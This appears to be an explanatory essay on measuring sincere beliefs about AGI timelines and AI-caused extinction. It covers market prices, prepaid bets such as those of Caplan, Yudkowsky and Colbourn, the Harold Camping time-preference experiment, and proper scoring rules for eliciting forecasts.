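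Several explanations fit the fall in bond yields around AI model releases. As in Maresca's model, workers and cautious savers may fear that AI will make them poorer, so they buy safe bonds. AI may also enrich people who save most of what they gain, partly in bonds. Faster growth might make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation. Daniel Björkegren calls the fall a puzzle in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi report that he found falling yields around releases of closed models and rising yields around releases of models whose weights anyone can download. That difference would be hard to explain with a theory based only on when AGI will arrive.

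The study is good evidence that investors, as a group, think AI could matter for the whole economy. We can't derive a timeline from it, because a fall in yields could mean a higher p with a high m, or a lower p with a low m. The second reading is less likely because yields fell when Metaculus forecasters moved AGI closer. That supports the view that many bondholders expect to need money more if AI succeeds.

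### Contracts that pay years later

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price looks like a probability. For distant events, having money locked up distorts this price even if m is 1, just as it raises the break-even probability of a long bet.

A contract bought in October 2026 pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. A dollar invested elsewhere at 4% a year would grow to $1.18 by then. A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance expects an average payout of 95 cents from the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline. But 95 cents at the end of 2030 is worth only about 80 cents in October 2026. If the AGI contract costs 15 cents, the opposite contract costs about 85, so the sceptic would expect to do better investing elsewhere. The sceptic would buy the opposite contract only if the AGI contract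 cost more than about 20 cents, and would buy the AGI contract only if it cost less than about 4 cents. Any price between 4 and 20 cents is therefore compatible with every trader privately believing that the chance of AGI is 5%.

The gap is wider for contracts that take longer to pay. If a contract pays at the end of 2040, the same sceptic would have no profitable trade at any price between 3 and 46 cents. A headline that traders give AGI a 30% chance by 2040 could therefore be wrong by a factor of six without anyone missing a profitable trade. An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on money held in open positions. If it paid 2%, the range of uninformative prices for the 2030 contract would shrink from about 15 cents to about 8, and if it paid the full 4% the range would disappear.

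Paying interest on positions would not change how little money might be worth to traders after AGI, which pushes prices the other way. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, and expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to them if it arrives (m = 0.1), should pay at most 9 cents for the contract with full interest and about 8 cents without it. Suppose half the traders in a market that pays no interest are such believers and the other half are sceptics who give AGI a 5% chance. If the contract costs 10 cents, neither group has any reason to trade, so reading the price as a 10% chance would misstate every trader's belief.

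Traders can avoid both problems by selling early. A believer with no use for money after AGI might buy the 2030 contract at 10 cents, expecting an impressive new model to raise the price to 25 cents within a year, and spend the profit before AGI arrives. Her purchase then depends on what she expects other traders to think next year, so it tests her stated timeline only indirectly. She also needs enough active traders to find a buyer.

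Chow and colleagues hoped for real-money markets in long-run economic growth, such as bonds whose payments rise with GDP. They did not think forecasts on Metaculus, or on sites that use play money, could replace financial prices, because nobody there loses real money by leaving a mistake uncorrected. But Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' capital either, and a forecaster who expects to be dead or rich after AGI has no financial reason to misstate their forecast.

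## Bets in which the sceptic pays first

Someone who correctly bets that AGI will kill everyone can't collect the winnings. In a prepaid bet the sceptic therefore pays at the start, and the believer pays back a larger sum if the predicted event hasn't happened by a set date.

Suppose a sceptic and a believer bet on whether humanity will die out within four years. The sceptic pays the believer $100 on the first day, and the believer can spend it immediately. If humanity dies out in that time, the believer repays nothing. If people are still alive after four years, the believer owes the sceptic $200, usually adjusted for inflation.

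In this bet, the sceptic pays the believer $100 now, and the believer promises to repay $200 if extinction has not come by the agreed date. If the believer's credence in extinction before that date is q, then the believer's expected gain, ignoring interest, is 100 − 200(1 − q) dollars, which is zero when q is 50%. If the promised repayment were $1,000, the break-even credence would be 90%.

### Three prepaid bets on extinction

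In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky will owe him $200 plus inflation if "nonaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published on Econlib, he wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world.

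Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to take advantage of Caplan's winning streak. He said the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but that readers might draw conclusions from how survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

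*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet modelled on this one. Colbourn is an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and had a roughly 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he names, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. Grilo expected to name an animal welfare charity.

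Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn is to pay him back $500 plus inflation on 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks this is a much better deal for him than the original bet, because he will double his money in under four years instead of about thirteen. He adds that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

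| Sceptic and believer | Sceptic pays | Believer repays, plus inflation | Length | Interest rate above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | 13 years | About 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | About 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | Just under 4 years | About 20% a year |

If interest is ignored, the break-even probability is 50% in all three bets, but their interest rates differ by a factor of almost four. Caplan wrote in 2017 that he saw his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting.

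### The loan objection

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would also spare him from repaying his mortgage. He thought the bet made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record, but was just a loan without the public debate.

The objection is a strong one because extinction cancels every debt. Suppose a believer wants money now and can get the same amount from a bet or from a bank. In both cases the believer repays only if the world survives, so the expected saving from choosing the bank is

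(1 − q) × (repayment on the bet − repayment on the loan).

The believer should take whichever is cheaper, the loan or the bet. If the loan is cheaper, the saving from choosing it is positive at any credence below 100%. The believer's credence affects the size of the saving but never which option is better.

Zach Stein-Perlman applied this argument to Colbourn in the comments on Grilo's post. He estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years, instead of €20,000 plus inflation. Even before inflation, the loan would save Colbourn €5,000 if the world survives, so the expected saving is €4,500 for someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, €2,500 at 50% and €500 at 90%. Stein-Perlman concluded that the going rate for such a bet should be the rate for a four-year personal loan.

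A reader of Daniel Kokotajlo's *How can I bet on short timelines* suggested that he take $100 immediately and return $1,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo replied that he had already done this, but that it was strictly worse than a low-interest loan, on which he would pay back about $130.

An observer therefore can't infer a minimum credence from the believer's acceptance of the bet. A person who considers extinction by AI absurd, but is paying 25% above inflation on a credit card, could sensibly take $250 from Caplan to pay off the card. The 50% break-even is correct only for people who have no other way to move money between years and who value a dollar now as much as a dollar in 2030 if they live that long.

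The objection applies to the sceptic too. Grilo would otherwise have kept his money in a fund of global shares. If the world ends, the shares and Colbourn's promise will both be worthless, so Grilo only had to estimate what Colbourn would repay if they both survived. Someone who gave extinction a 50% chance, and had already decided to stay invested until 2028, could have taken Grilo's side for the same reason. The risk of extinction would affect that choice only if they would otherwise have spent the €10,000 straight away.

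### Why Colbourn bet anyway

A believer may accept a bet that costs more than a loan because they can't get the loan, or because they want people to see the bet. Colbourn gave both reasons.

Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could get loans secured on cryptocurrency, and was paying about 10% on one. But he worried that the rate might rise above 15% and that he might lose the collateral. A commenter suggested that he sell his investments, put half the proceeds back into the market with borrowed money, and spend the other half. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall in prices could then wipe him out.

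He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028. If so, taking €10,000 early and repaying €20,000 later was worthwhile even if he was certain to survive, so accepting the bet did not imply any minimum credence in extinction. He presumably valued early money so highly because he sincerely believed the danger was close, but nobody could work out a probability from that.

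Colbourn said his major motivation was signalling. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 and thought a small bet would have less impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He would have preferred to bet against an "e/acc", someone who wants AI development to go faster, rather than a fellow effective altruist. Bettors can value the publicity more than the stake, which is a problem for public bets generally as tests of belief.

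A pretender who makes a prepaid bet for publicity still expects to lose more on it than a believer would. If Colbourn could have borrowed at 10% above inflation, he would have owed about €14,200 in January 2028, so the bet costs him about €5,800 more than a loan if the world survives. He put the chance of extinction before the repayment date at roughly 50%, so his expected extra cost was about €2,900. For a pretender who privately put it at 1%, it would be about €5,750. But a campaigner might consider either amount a reasonable price for attention, so the bet is weak evidence that Colbourn's 50% was sincere.

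The stakes in the two bets with Caplan are too small to provide even that much evidence. A reader of the 2017 post mocked the idea of showing sincerity about the most important issues of the day by betting sums that are trivial compared with the bettor's income over thirteen years.

### Getting repaid

In a prepaid bet the sceptic bears all the counterparty risk. Grilo calculated that his €10,000 would otherwise have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028, at 5% a year above inflation, the historical return on global shares. The bet was therefore worthwhile if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 repayment. He expected to realise 90% of the bet's potential benefits, partly because Colbourn was betting for altruistic reasons.

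If the believer were less trustworthy, the risk of default could account for the whole interest rate, and the terms would look the same if neither party had any view about AI. A lender who wants 5% above inflation and thinks there is a 40% chance of getting nothing back would have to charge about 21%.

A believer's sincerity can also make repayment less likely. Under the 2017 post, a reader suggested that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his devotion to the idea that AI might kill everyone. Under Grilo's post, a commenter asked why anyone who expected the world to end within four years would care about a few years of bad reputation, and said this made him wary of such bets. Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at about 60%, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. He said he valued his reputation more than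 the money at stake.

The bettor who would have to repay the money had trouble finding any other guarantee. He offered his house as collateral but was told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. An escrow account would tie up the funds and require a trusted third party, and an automated contract on a blockchain would need collateral worth much more than the debt in case the cryptocurrency's price fell. Paying in donations made trust easier because Grilo already gave thousands of euros a year to charity.

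A guarantee also removes most of what the believer gains. To receive €10,000 with full security, the believer has to lock up €20,000, which would be useless if the world ended. Several people told Colbourn he would do better to give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if Colbourn couldn't afford this, Grilo should worry that Colbourn couldn't repay €20,000 later.

Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 invested at 5% above inflation. If he takes the bet, passes Grilo's money to PauseAI and repays the debt in January 2028, he is left with about €4,000. If he instead gives PauseAI €10,000 of his own and makes no bet, the group gets the same amount and he is left with about €12,000. The bet leaves him better off only if his investments more than double after inflation. Colbourn hoped they would, because one start-up might succeed spectacularly or cryptocurrency might soar.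 A commenter had already said that anyone in this position was betting on high returns to capital and not really on doom.

### Extinction and the arrival of AGI

The believer in a prepaid extinction bet needs AGI to arrive in time and also to kill everyone before the date. If AGI is the only threat, q is

(chance of AGI by the date) × (chance that it causes extinction before the date if it arrives).

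Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone by then if it came. Their probability of extinction by that date, q, is 4.5%. Someone who puts those chances at 50% and 90% has a q of 45%. The first person has a much shorter timeline but less reason to expect to keep the money.

The gap between AGI's arrival and extinction matters as well. If AGI appeared in 2029 and killed everyone in 2031, Yudkowsky would have been right about the danger but would still owe Caplan $200 in 2030. Kokotajlo's "point of no return" could pass years before anyone died.

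A reader of the 2017 post, writing as "entirelyuseless", described having paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in a bet that would return $1,000 plus inflation if somebody created nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even if that outcome had a 1% chance. He could have accepted because he thought such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because he thought nobody would build one while both bettors were alive to settle. The reader thought the main uncertainty was whether superintelligence would arrive at all.

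### Whether sincere pessimists would borrow

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers who took their view seriously "obviously would so borrow". Borrowing is a better test than the prepaid bet in one respect, because a believer's credence affects whether borrowing is worthwhile but not the choice between a bet and a loan.

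Consider someone who is content with their present spending and would value a dollar equally now and in ten years if they were sure to be alive. If they think there is a 50% chance of extinction within the decade, a ten-year loan is attractive to them at any rate up to about 7% above inflation. At 30% the limit is 3.6%, and at 10% it is about 1%. Few people can borrow without security for a decade at 3.6% above inflation, so someone who thinks the chance is 30% would often have no reason to borrow.

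How much they would borrow also depends on their credence. Suppose a worker has forty years ahead of her, earns the same income every year, values money logarithmically and can borrow at a rate equal to inflation. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end after ten years, she should spend 60% more than her income until then and 20% less afterwards if it survives. By the tenth year she would owe six years' income. If she puts the chance at 10%, she should spend only 8% more and would owe less than one year's income, which many people could raise by saving less.

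Caplan is therefore right that someone who sincerely gives extinction a 50% chance within ten years has a reason to borrow heavily, but they would have trouble finding a lender. One person who answered Kokotajlo's question in *How can I bet on short timelines* said that most lenders lend little more than the value of a borrower's collateral, since they would probably not get the rest back even if the world survived. They suggested venture capital or charitable grants instead, but a grant-maker expects a plan for reducing the danger and wouldn't pay for personal luxuries.

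Pessimists also vary in what they want money for. Kokotajlo said he could continue his research without more of it, and Colbourn said his main goal for the next few years was to make doom less likely. Someone who spends their working life trying to prevent extinction may have little interest in borrowing to pay for a holiday. But a campaigner who thinks money is much more useful now than later still has reason to borrow for the campaign, as Stein-Perlman recommended.

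The evidence about what pessimists do is anecdotal. Caplan reports on people he has met. Colbourn, who might be expected to know of counterexamples, said he had "not really heard of anyone" borrowing against investments in the way the commenter had suggested. He had a crypto-backed loan himself, but he also hoped his investments would more than double, so borrowing would have made sense to him without any fear of AI. The people said to have stopped saving for retirement because of AGI are slightly better evidence, provided they were saving before they changed their minds.

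Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates is Caplan's claim applied to everyone at once. Low rates may show that most people don't expect doom or riches soon, but they can't show whether the few thousand who say they do are sincere.

An individual's lack of debt is strong evidence of insincerity only when their claim is extreme. Someone who announces a 90% chance of extinction within five years but keeps paying extra into a pension they can't touch for twenty is acting as if they expect to need it. A person who sincerely believes the chance is 10% by 2040 could leave their finances almost unchanged.

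### The followers of Harold Camping

A group of economists tested in private whether people believed a dated prediction of the end of the world. Harold Camping, president of the American Christian network Family Radio, taught that God would take a chosen few to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed creation on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars promoting the May date. Money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, so a sincere follower should have given up almost any later payment for a small one before that date.

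For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside a Bible study that Camping led in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. Adventists also believe that Christ will return soon, but hold that nobody can know the date. The researchers paid each participant $5 for taking part and gave $3 to the participant's organisation.

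The participants chose between a cheque for $5 that day and a cheque for some larger amount payable in four weeks, after the predicted end. A sheet showed fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and each person circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 immediately. The lowest amount circled was their cutoff. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count and, if it did, drew a ball. If the person had circled the amount on the ball, they got a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead; otherwise they got $5 that day.

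The procedure gives people no reason to misstate their cutoff. The draw sets the amount, so asking for more can't raise the payment and risks losing a later cheque the person would have preferred. For someone who values every dollar equally and doesn't mind waiting, a 50% belief in the prophecy implies a cutoff of $10, and an 80% belief implies $25.

Participants made their choices privately, and the researchers promised not to publish individual answers or collect identifying details. The researchers excluded four of the 27 people recruited at Camping's meetings. Two were observers who weren't followers, and the other two were a mother and daughter, excluded because the mother had broken the rules by discussing the experiment with her daughter. The final sample was 23 followers and 29 Adventists.

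All but one of the followers preferred $5 immediately to anything less than $500 in four weeks, and nearly all preferred it even to $500. The exception was willing to wait for $200. Among the Adventists, the smallest payment worth waiting for had a median of $7 and an average of about $20, which is ordinary impatience in laboratory studies. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

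Augenblick and colleagues used the median Adventist, who valued $7 in four weeks the same as $5 now, to estimate how much the followers would have discounted later payments without the prophecy. At that rate, $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 now. Someone who takes $5 now instead must think there is less than a 1.4% chance of being around to use the $500, so the followers' belief in the prophecy was at least 98.6%. In the questionnaire, where nothing was at stake, most of them had said they were certain.

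The experiment also varied how much money a follower would give up by pretending to believe. For some participants the choice counted only if four coins all came up heads, a chance of about 6%, and for others it counted if a single coin did, a chance of 50%. When a choice counted, someone with a cutoff of $5 would receive $79 on average. A follower who privately doubted the prophecy but insisted on $5 immediately would therefore have given up about $37 on average in the 50% group and about $5 in the 6% group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups, but with 23 followers they could have detected only a large one.

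These choices are much better evidence than a public bet because they were private. A follower could not impress the congregation by turning down $500 on a form only the researchers would see. Some may have wanted to prove their faith to themselves or to God, and $37 may be a small price for that. The researchers would have liked to offer more than $500, but ethics rules barred sums that could be considered coercive. About half the people they approached declined after reading the consent form. Others refused because the task seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath. These were probably the stricter believers, so the sample may understate how firmly Camping's followers believed him. Augenblick and colleagues published the study in the Journal of Public Economics in 2016 and kept the conclusion that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere.

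Some followers also acted as Caplan expects sincere pessimists to act. Press reports described believers who emptied their bank accounts or wound down their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions. They were sincere and nearly certain, but the day passed and they were wrong. Members of an online forum then proposed a series of new dates, each within about a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual" judgement had taken place.

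### Why a 30% credence is harder to detect

The experiment worked because the followers were almost certain and the date was at most two weeks away. It would have worked less well with anyone less certain. In the researchers' model, someone who values their first dollars most and demands more than $5 to wait must be planning to keep less than $5 for after the predicted date. A follower who gave the prophecy a 50% chance would probably want to keep more than that in case it failed. They could then accept $8 in four weeks and spend $5 of their savings now, which would leave them better off if the world continued and no worse off if it ended. This is the loan objection again, with savings in place of a bank loan. People may not reason this way about a $5 offer, but the more carefully they did, the less their choices would reveal a moderate belief.

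The test couldn't detect some substantial beliefs, such as the Adventists'. On average they gave about a 40% chance that Judgement Day would come within their lifetimes. Spread evenly over forty years, that is about a 0.1% chance in any four weeks, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than one cent.

A forecaster who gives AI a 30% chance of causing extinction within ten years is in much the same position. If the risk is constant, a four-week delay should raise her cutoff from $7 to about $7.02. Offering money payable in ten years makes the effect larger but harder to distinguish from impatience. Someone who discounts the future at 4% a year would want $7.40 in ten years instead of $5 now, or $10.57 if she also saw a 30% chance of extinction by then. A person who had never heard of AI and discounted at 7.8% a year would also want $10.57. A respondent might also doubt that the researchers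 would still be there to pay her.

Camping's date let the researchers separate belief from impatience, because even an impatient person would value money payable on 20 May and on 22 May almost equally, while a believer would value them very differently. A forecast spread over a decade has no such pair of days. A researcher could still ask the same forecaster about several delays, both before and after her timeline shortened, since her impatience would probably stay fairly constant. But her answers would change little unless her credence had changed a lot.

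## Proper scoring rules applied to AGI dates

A bet or a delayed payment reveals a forecaster's moderate credence only roughly. A research funder who wants the exact number can ask her to state a probability that AGI will arrive by a certain date, then pay her after that date according to how close her answer was to the outcome. The payment formula determines whether she has a reason to state her actual credence.

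The most obvious payment formula gives a forecaster a reason to lie. Suppose a funder promises her $1,000 multiplied by the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If she writes 20%, she will get $200 if AGI arrives by then and $800 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $680. If she writes 0%, she will get nothing if AGI arrives and $1,000 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $800. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the same flaw with a die. Someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance gets a better average score by claiming that the chance is 5%.

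*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report gives a person a higher expected score than reporting their own credence does, and as strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, to a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let S be the prize, r the reported probability and p the forecaster's credence. The funder pays S × [1 − (1 − r)²] if AGI arrives and S × (1 − r²) if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore expects to lose this share of the prize:

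p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report r affects her expected loss only through the term (r − p)², where p is the probability she actually believes. This term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper, and misreporting costs her S(r − p)² on average.

With a $1,000 prize, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and reports it can expect $840. If she reports 50% instead, she gets $750 whatever happens, so the exaggeration costs her $90 on average. Small exaggerations cost very little, and rounding 18% up to 20% loses her only 40 cents.

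The quadratic rule is equivalent to a long list of small bets. If the forecaster raises her report from 20% to 21%, she will receive $15.90 more if AGI arrives and $4.10 less if it doesn't, which is a bet with a break-even probability of 20.5%. Each further percentage point adds another bet with a total pot of $20 and a slightly higher break-even. Someone who believes 20% but reports 50% has accepted thirty bets on which she expects to lose a total of $90. A public challenge usually offers one bet, but the quadratic rule offers one at every break-even, so any misreport means wrongly accepting or refusing some of them.

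The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is zero if she gave that outcome a probability of 1 and negative otherwise. If she believes AGI will arrive by a given date with probability p but reports r, her expected score is p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this function with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals p, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

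The two rules differ most near 0% and 100%. Under the quadratic rule, a sceptic who believes 5% and claims 1% expects to lose as much as someone who believes 50% and claims 46%. Under the logarithmic rule, the sceptic expects to lose about thirteen times as much. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for catching people who dismiss AGI more firmly in public than in private. But someone who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, so a funder would need to cap the penalty before using the rule to set payments.

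Infinitely many other rules are proper. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described a way to construct them, which Gneiting and Raftery later made rigorous. The construction starts with any curve that bends upwards over the credences from 0% to 100%. The curve's height at each credence is the payment an honest forecaster with that credence expects. The tangent to the curve at the reported probability sets the actual payments: its height at 100% is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0% is the payment if it doesn't. A forecaster's expected payment is therefore the tangent's height at her true credence. Because the curve bends upwards, a tangent at any other point lies below the curve there, so misreporting lowers her expected payment.

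### Scoring a whole timeline

If a funder asks for only one year, the payment formula determines which year an honest forecaster should give. A forecaster might think 2029 is the most likely year but have a median of 2032. She should say 2029 if the funder pays only for naming the exact year, and 2032 if the funder deducts a fixed sum for each year of error and treats "never" as some late final year.

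A funder can learn more by asking for the probability of AGI by each of several dates and scoring each answer with the quadratic rule. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper rules is also proper, so the forecaster should report her credence for each date. Suppose a believer and a sceptic submit these forecasts in late 2026, and the funder offers up to $250 for each date.

| AGI by the end of | Believer | Sceptic |
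|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 1% |
| 2028 | 25% | 3% |
| 2029 | 40% | 6% |
| 2030 | 50% | 10% |

At the end of 2030 the funder checks which dates AGI had met and adds up the payments.

| Outcome | Believer is paid | Sceptic is paid |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | $879 | $996 |
| AGI arrives in 2029 | $829 | $576 |
| AGI arrives in 2027 | $504 | $96 |

If AGI arrives in 2029, for instance, the believer loses a little for giving 10% and 25% to the first two dates, and more for giving only 40% and 50% to the later dates, by which AGI had arrived. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the sceptic earns $117 more than the believer, but this doesn't mean the believer was insincere or even unreasonable, since she gave that outcome a 50% chance.

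The scoring rule tests their sincerity when they submit their forecasts. Someone who held the sceptic's probabilities but submitted the believer's would earn $83 less on average than by submitting their own, and so would a believer who submitted the sceptic's to look respectable.

With enough dates, this sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared error at every possible date. The loss is measured in years, so a forecaster who is certain of 2030 loses six years if AGI arrives in 2036. A forecaster who spread her probability over several dates gets some credit for the part she put near 2036.

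For AGI, the score needs a final date. If someone gives a 10% chance that AGI will never arrive and it arrives in 2036, their 10% error continues at every later date, and the total is infinite. Stopping the count at a date chosen in advance keeps the total finite. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the forecast is scored as "not yet arrived" for every date up to the final one. Probabilities for later dates go unscored, so with a final date of 2030, two people who agree up to then but have medians of 2035 and 2080 would receive the same payment.

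If a funder tried to avoid this by waiting, and paid the forecaster only once AGI arrived, she would have a reason to report 100%. The payment for the case where AGI doesn't arrive discourages her from exaggerating.

The logarithmic rule can also score a distribution over dates, using the probability density that the forecaster placed on the actual date. This makes it sensitive to small disputes about when AGI arrived. If she put 30% on 2029 and 10% on 2030, her score depends heavily on whether the judges decide that a system passed the test in December 2029 or January 2030. Under the continuous ranked probability score, moving the date by a month changes the score by at most a month.

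### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

The proof that the quadratic rule is proper assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. A cautious person who puts the probability at 20% might instead report 50%, which guarantees her $750, or some number between 20% and 50%. If she values money logarithmically and the prize is all the money she will have, her best report is about 30%.

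Few forecasters are in that position. Under the same assumptions, someone with $50,000 would do best to report 20.2%, a distortion nobody would notice. If the prize were $100,000, they would do best to report 27%. Claiming 50% would then cost them $9,000 on average, but the prize would also pull the reports of honest, cautious people several points toward 50%.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize. After the outcome, the experimenter calculates the forecast's squared error and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if the error is below the number drawn. A report of 20% gives her a 36% chance of winning if AGI arrives and a 96% chance if it doesn't. Since she ends up with either the prize or nothing, she should maximise her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. By the same algebra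 as before, she does that by reporting her credence.

A 2010 draft of *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The computer showed each student how many of 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and asked for the chance of drawing a certain colour. Each student had one paid round under the lottery rule and one under the quadratic rule. Their reports were closer to the true probability under the lottery rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each person faced only one rule.

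A later experiment casts doubt on whether people respond to the lottery rule as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, for example eight in ten. The students then reported how likely red was, and the only sensible report was the chance they had just been told. They did this over ten rounds for an $8 prize.

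All the students read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 of them also saw the exact chance of winning that each possible report would give them, and they misreported far more often than another 60 who saw no numbers.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
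| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. When students knew the exact chances, more than half of their false reports on uneven odds lay between the truth and 50%. In another version, students learned the payments only gradually, from feedback after each round, and the share of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

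Danz and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk separately, and these didn't predict who misreported, so risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting. A better explanation is that a report closer to the middle seems to protect against the unlikely colour while giving up little. Someone told 80% who reports 70% raises her chance of winning on the unlikely colour from 36% to 51%, and lowers it on the likely colour only from 96% to 91%. Her overall chance falls by one percentage point, worth eight cents. One student wrote that he kept choosing 50% because it gave him a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened.

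The quadratic rule had the same problem. In an online experiment, 39% of reports on uneven odds were false when participants saw the payments, compared with 26% when they didn't. A *Replication Report* on the original study also found the pull toward the middle, but it reused the original data, so it isn't independent evidence.

The students had no reason to impress anyone, so their errors can't have been posturing. An AGI forecaster whose paid report is ten points closer to 50% than her published number may be hedging against a low payment. The pull toward 50% can also hide real disagreement. Danz and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come first in an arithmetic contest. When nobody saw the payment numbers, women's estimates were 15 points lower than those of men who had performed equally well. Among people who saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically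 significant. A survey that paid believers and sceptics in this way could make them appear to agree about AGI more than they do.

Telling forecasters only that honesty pays best produced the most accurate reports. This approach requires them to trust the funder, though, and Danz and colleagues were uncomfortable recommending a payment that participants can't check. As a compromise, they described how the random draw worked without listing the chances, and false reports stayed at about 25%.

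### When the prize loses its value

The value of money after AGI, m, distorts paid reports exactly as it distorts bets. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster's best report equals the highest break-even probability at which she should bet, so someone with a credence of 50% and an m of 0.1 should report 9%. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize loses its value too. Hossain and Okui acknowledged that their rule fails when a person has a private stake in the event. They cited a proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can then recover the person's probability unless the funder knows how much that person values money if the event happens and if it doesn't.

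As in a prepaid bet, a funder could immediately pay the forecaster the amount the quadratic rule would award her if AGI arrived by the deadline. If it didn't, she would return the excess over what the rule awards for that outcome. For a report of 80% and a $1,000 prize, she would receive $960 at once and return $600 if the deadline passed without AGI. No money would change hands after AGI, so m would no longer matter.

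The loan objection then applies again. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the deadline, but values a dollar today 20% more than a dollar at the deadline, should report 33%, because a higher report gets her more money upfront. The funder also bears the risk that she won't repay.

### Contests with one winner

Forecasting contests often give a prize only to the person with the best score. Reporting true beliefs is then no longer the best strategy, even under a proper scoring rule. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about their relative performance and found that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

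Suppose a hundred people all believe that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and whoever scores best on that question wins a single prize, split evenly if there is a tie. If 99 of them report 20%, the last can report 0% and win outright if AGI doesn't arrive, which she thinks is 80% likely. If the others all reason this way and report 0%, she would do better to report 100%, because a 20% chance of the whole prize is worth 25 times as much as an 80% chance of a hundredth of it. The contest would fill up with extreme forecasts that the people making them didn't believe.

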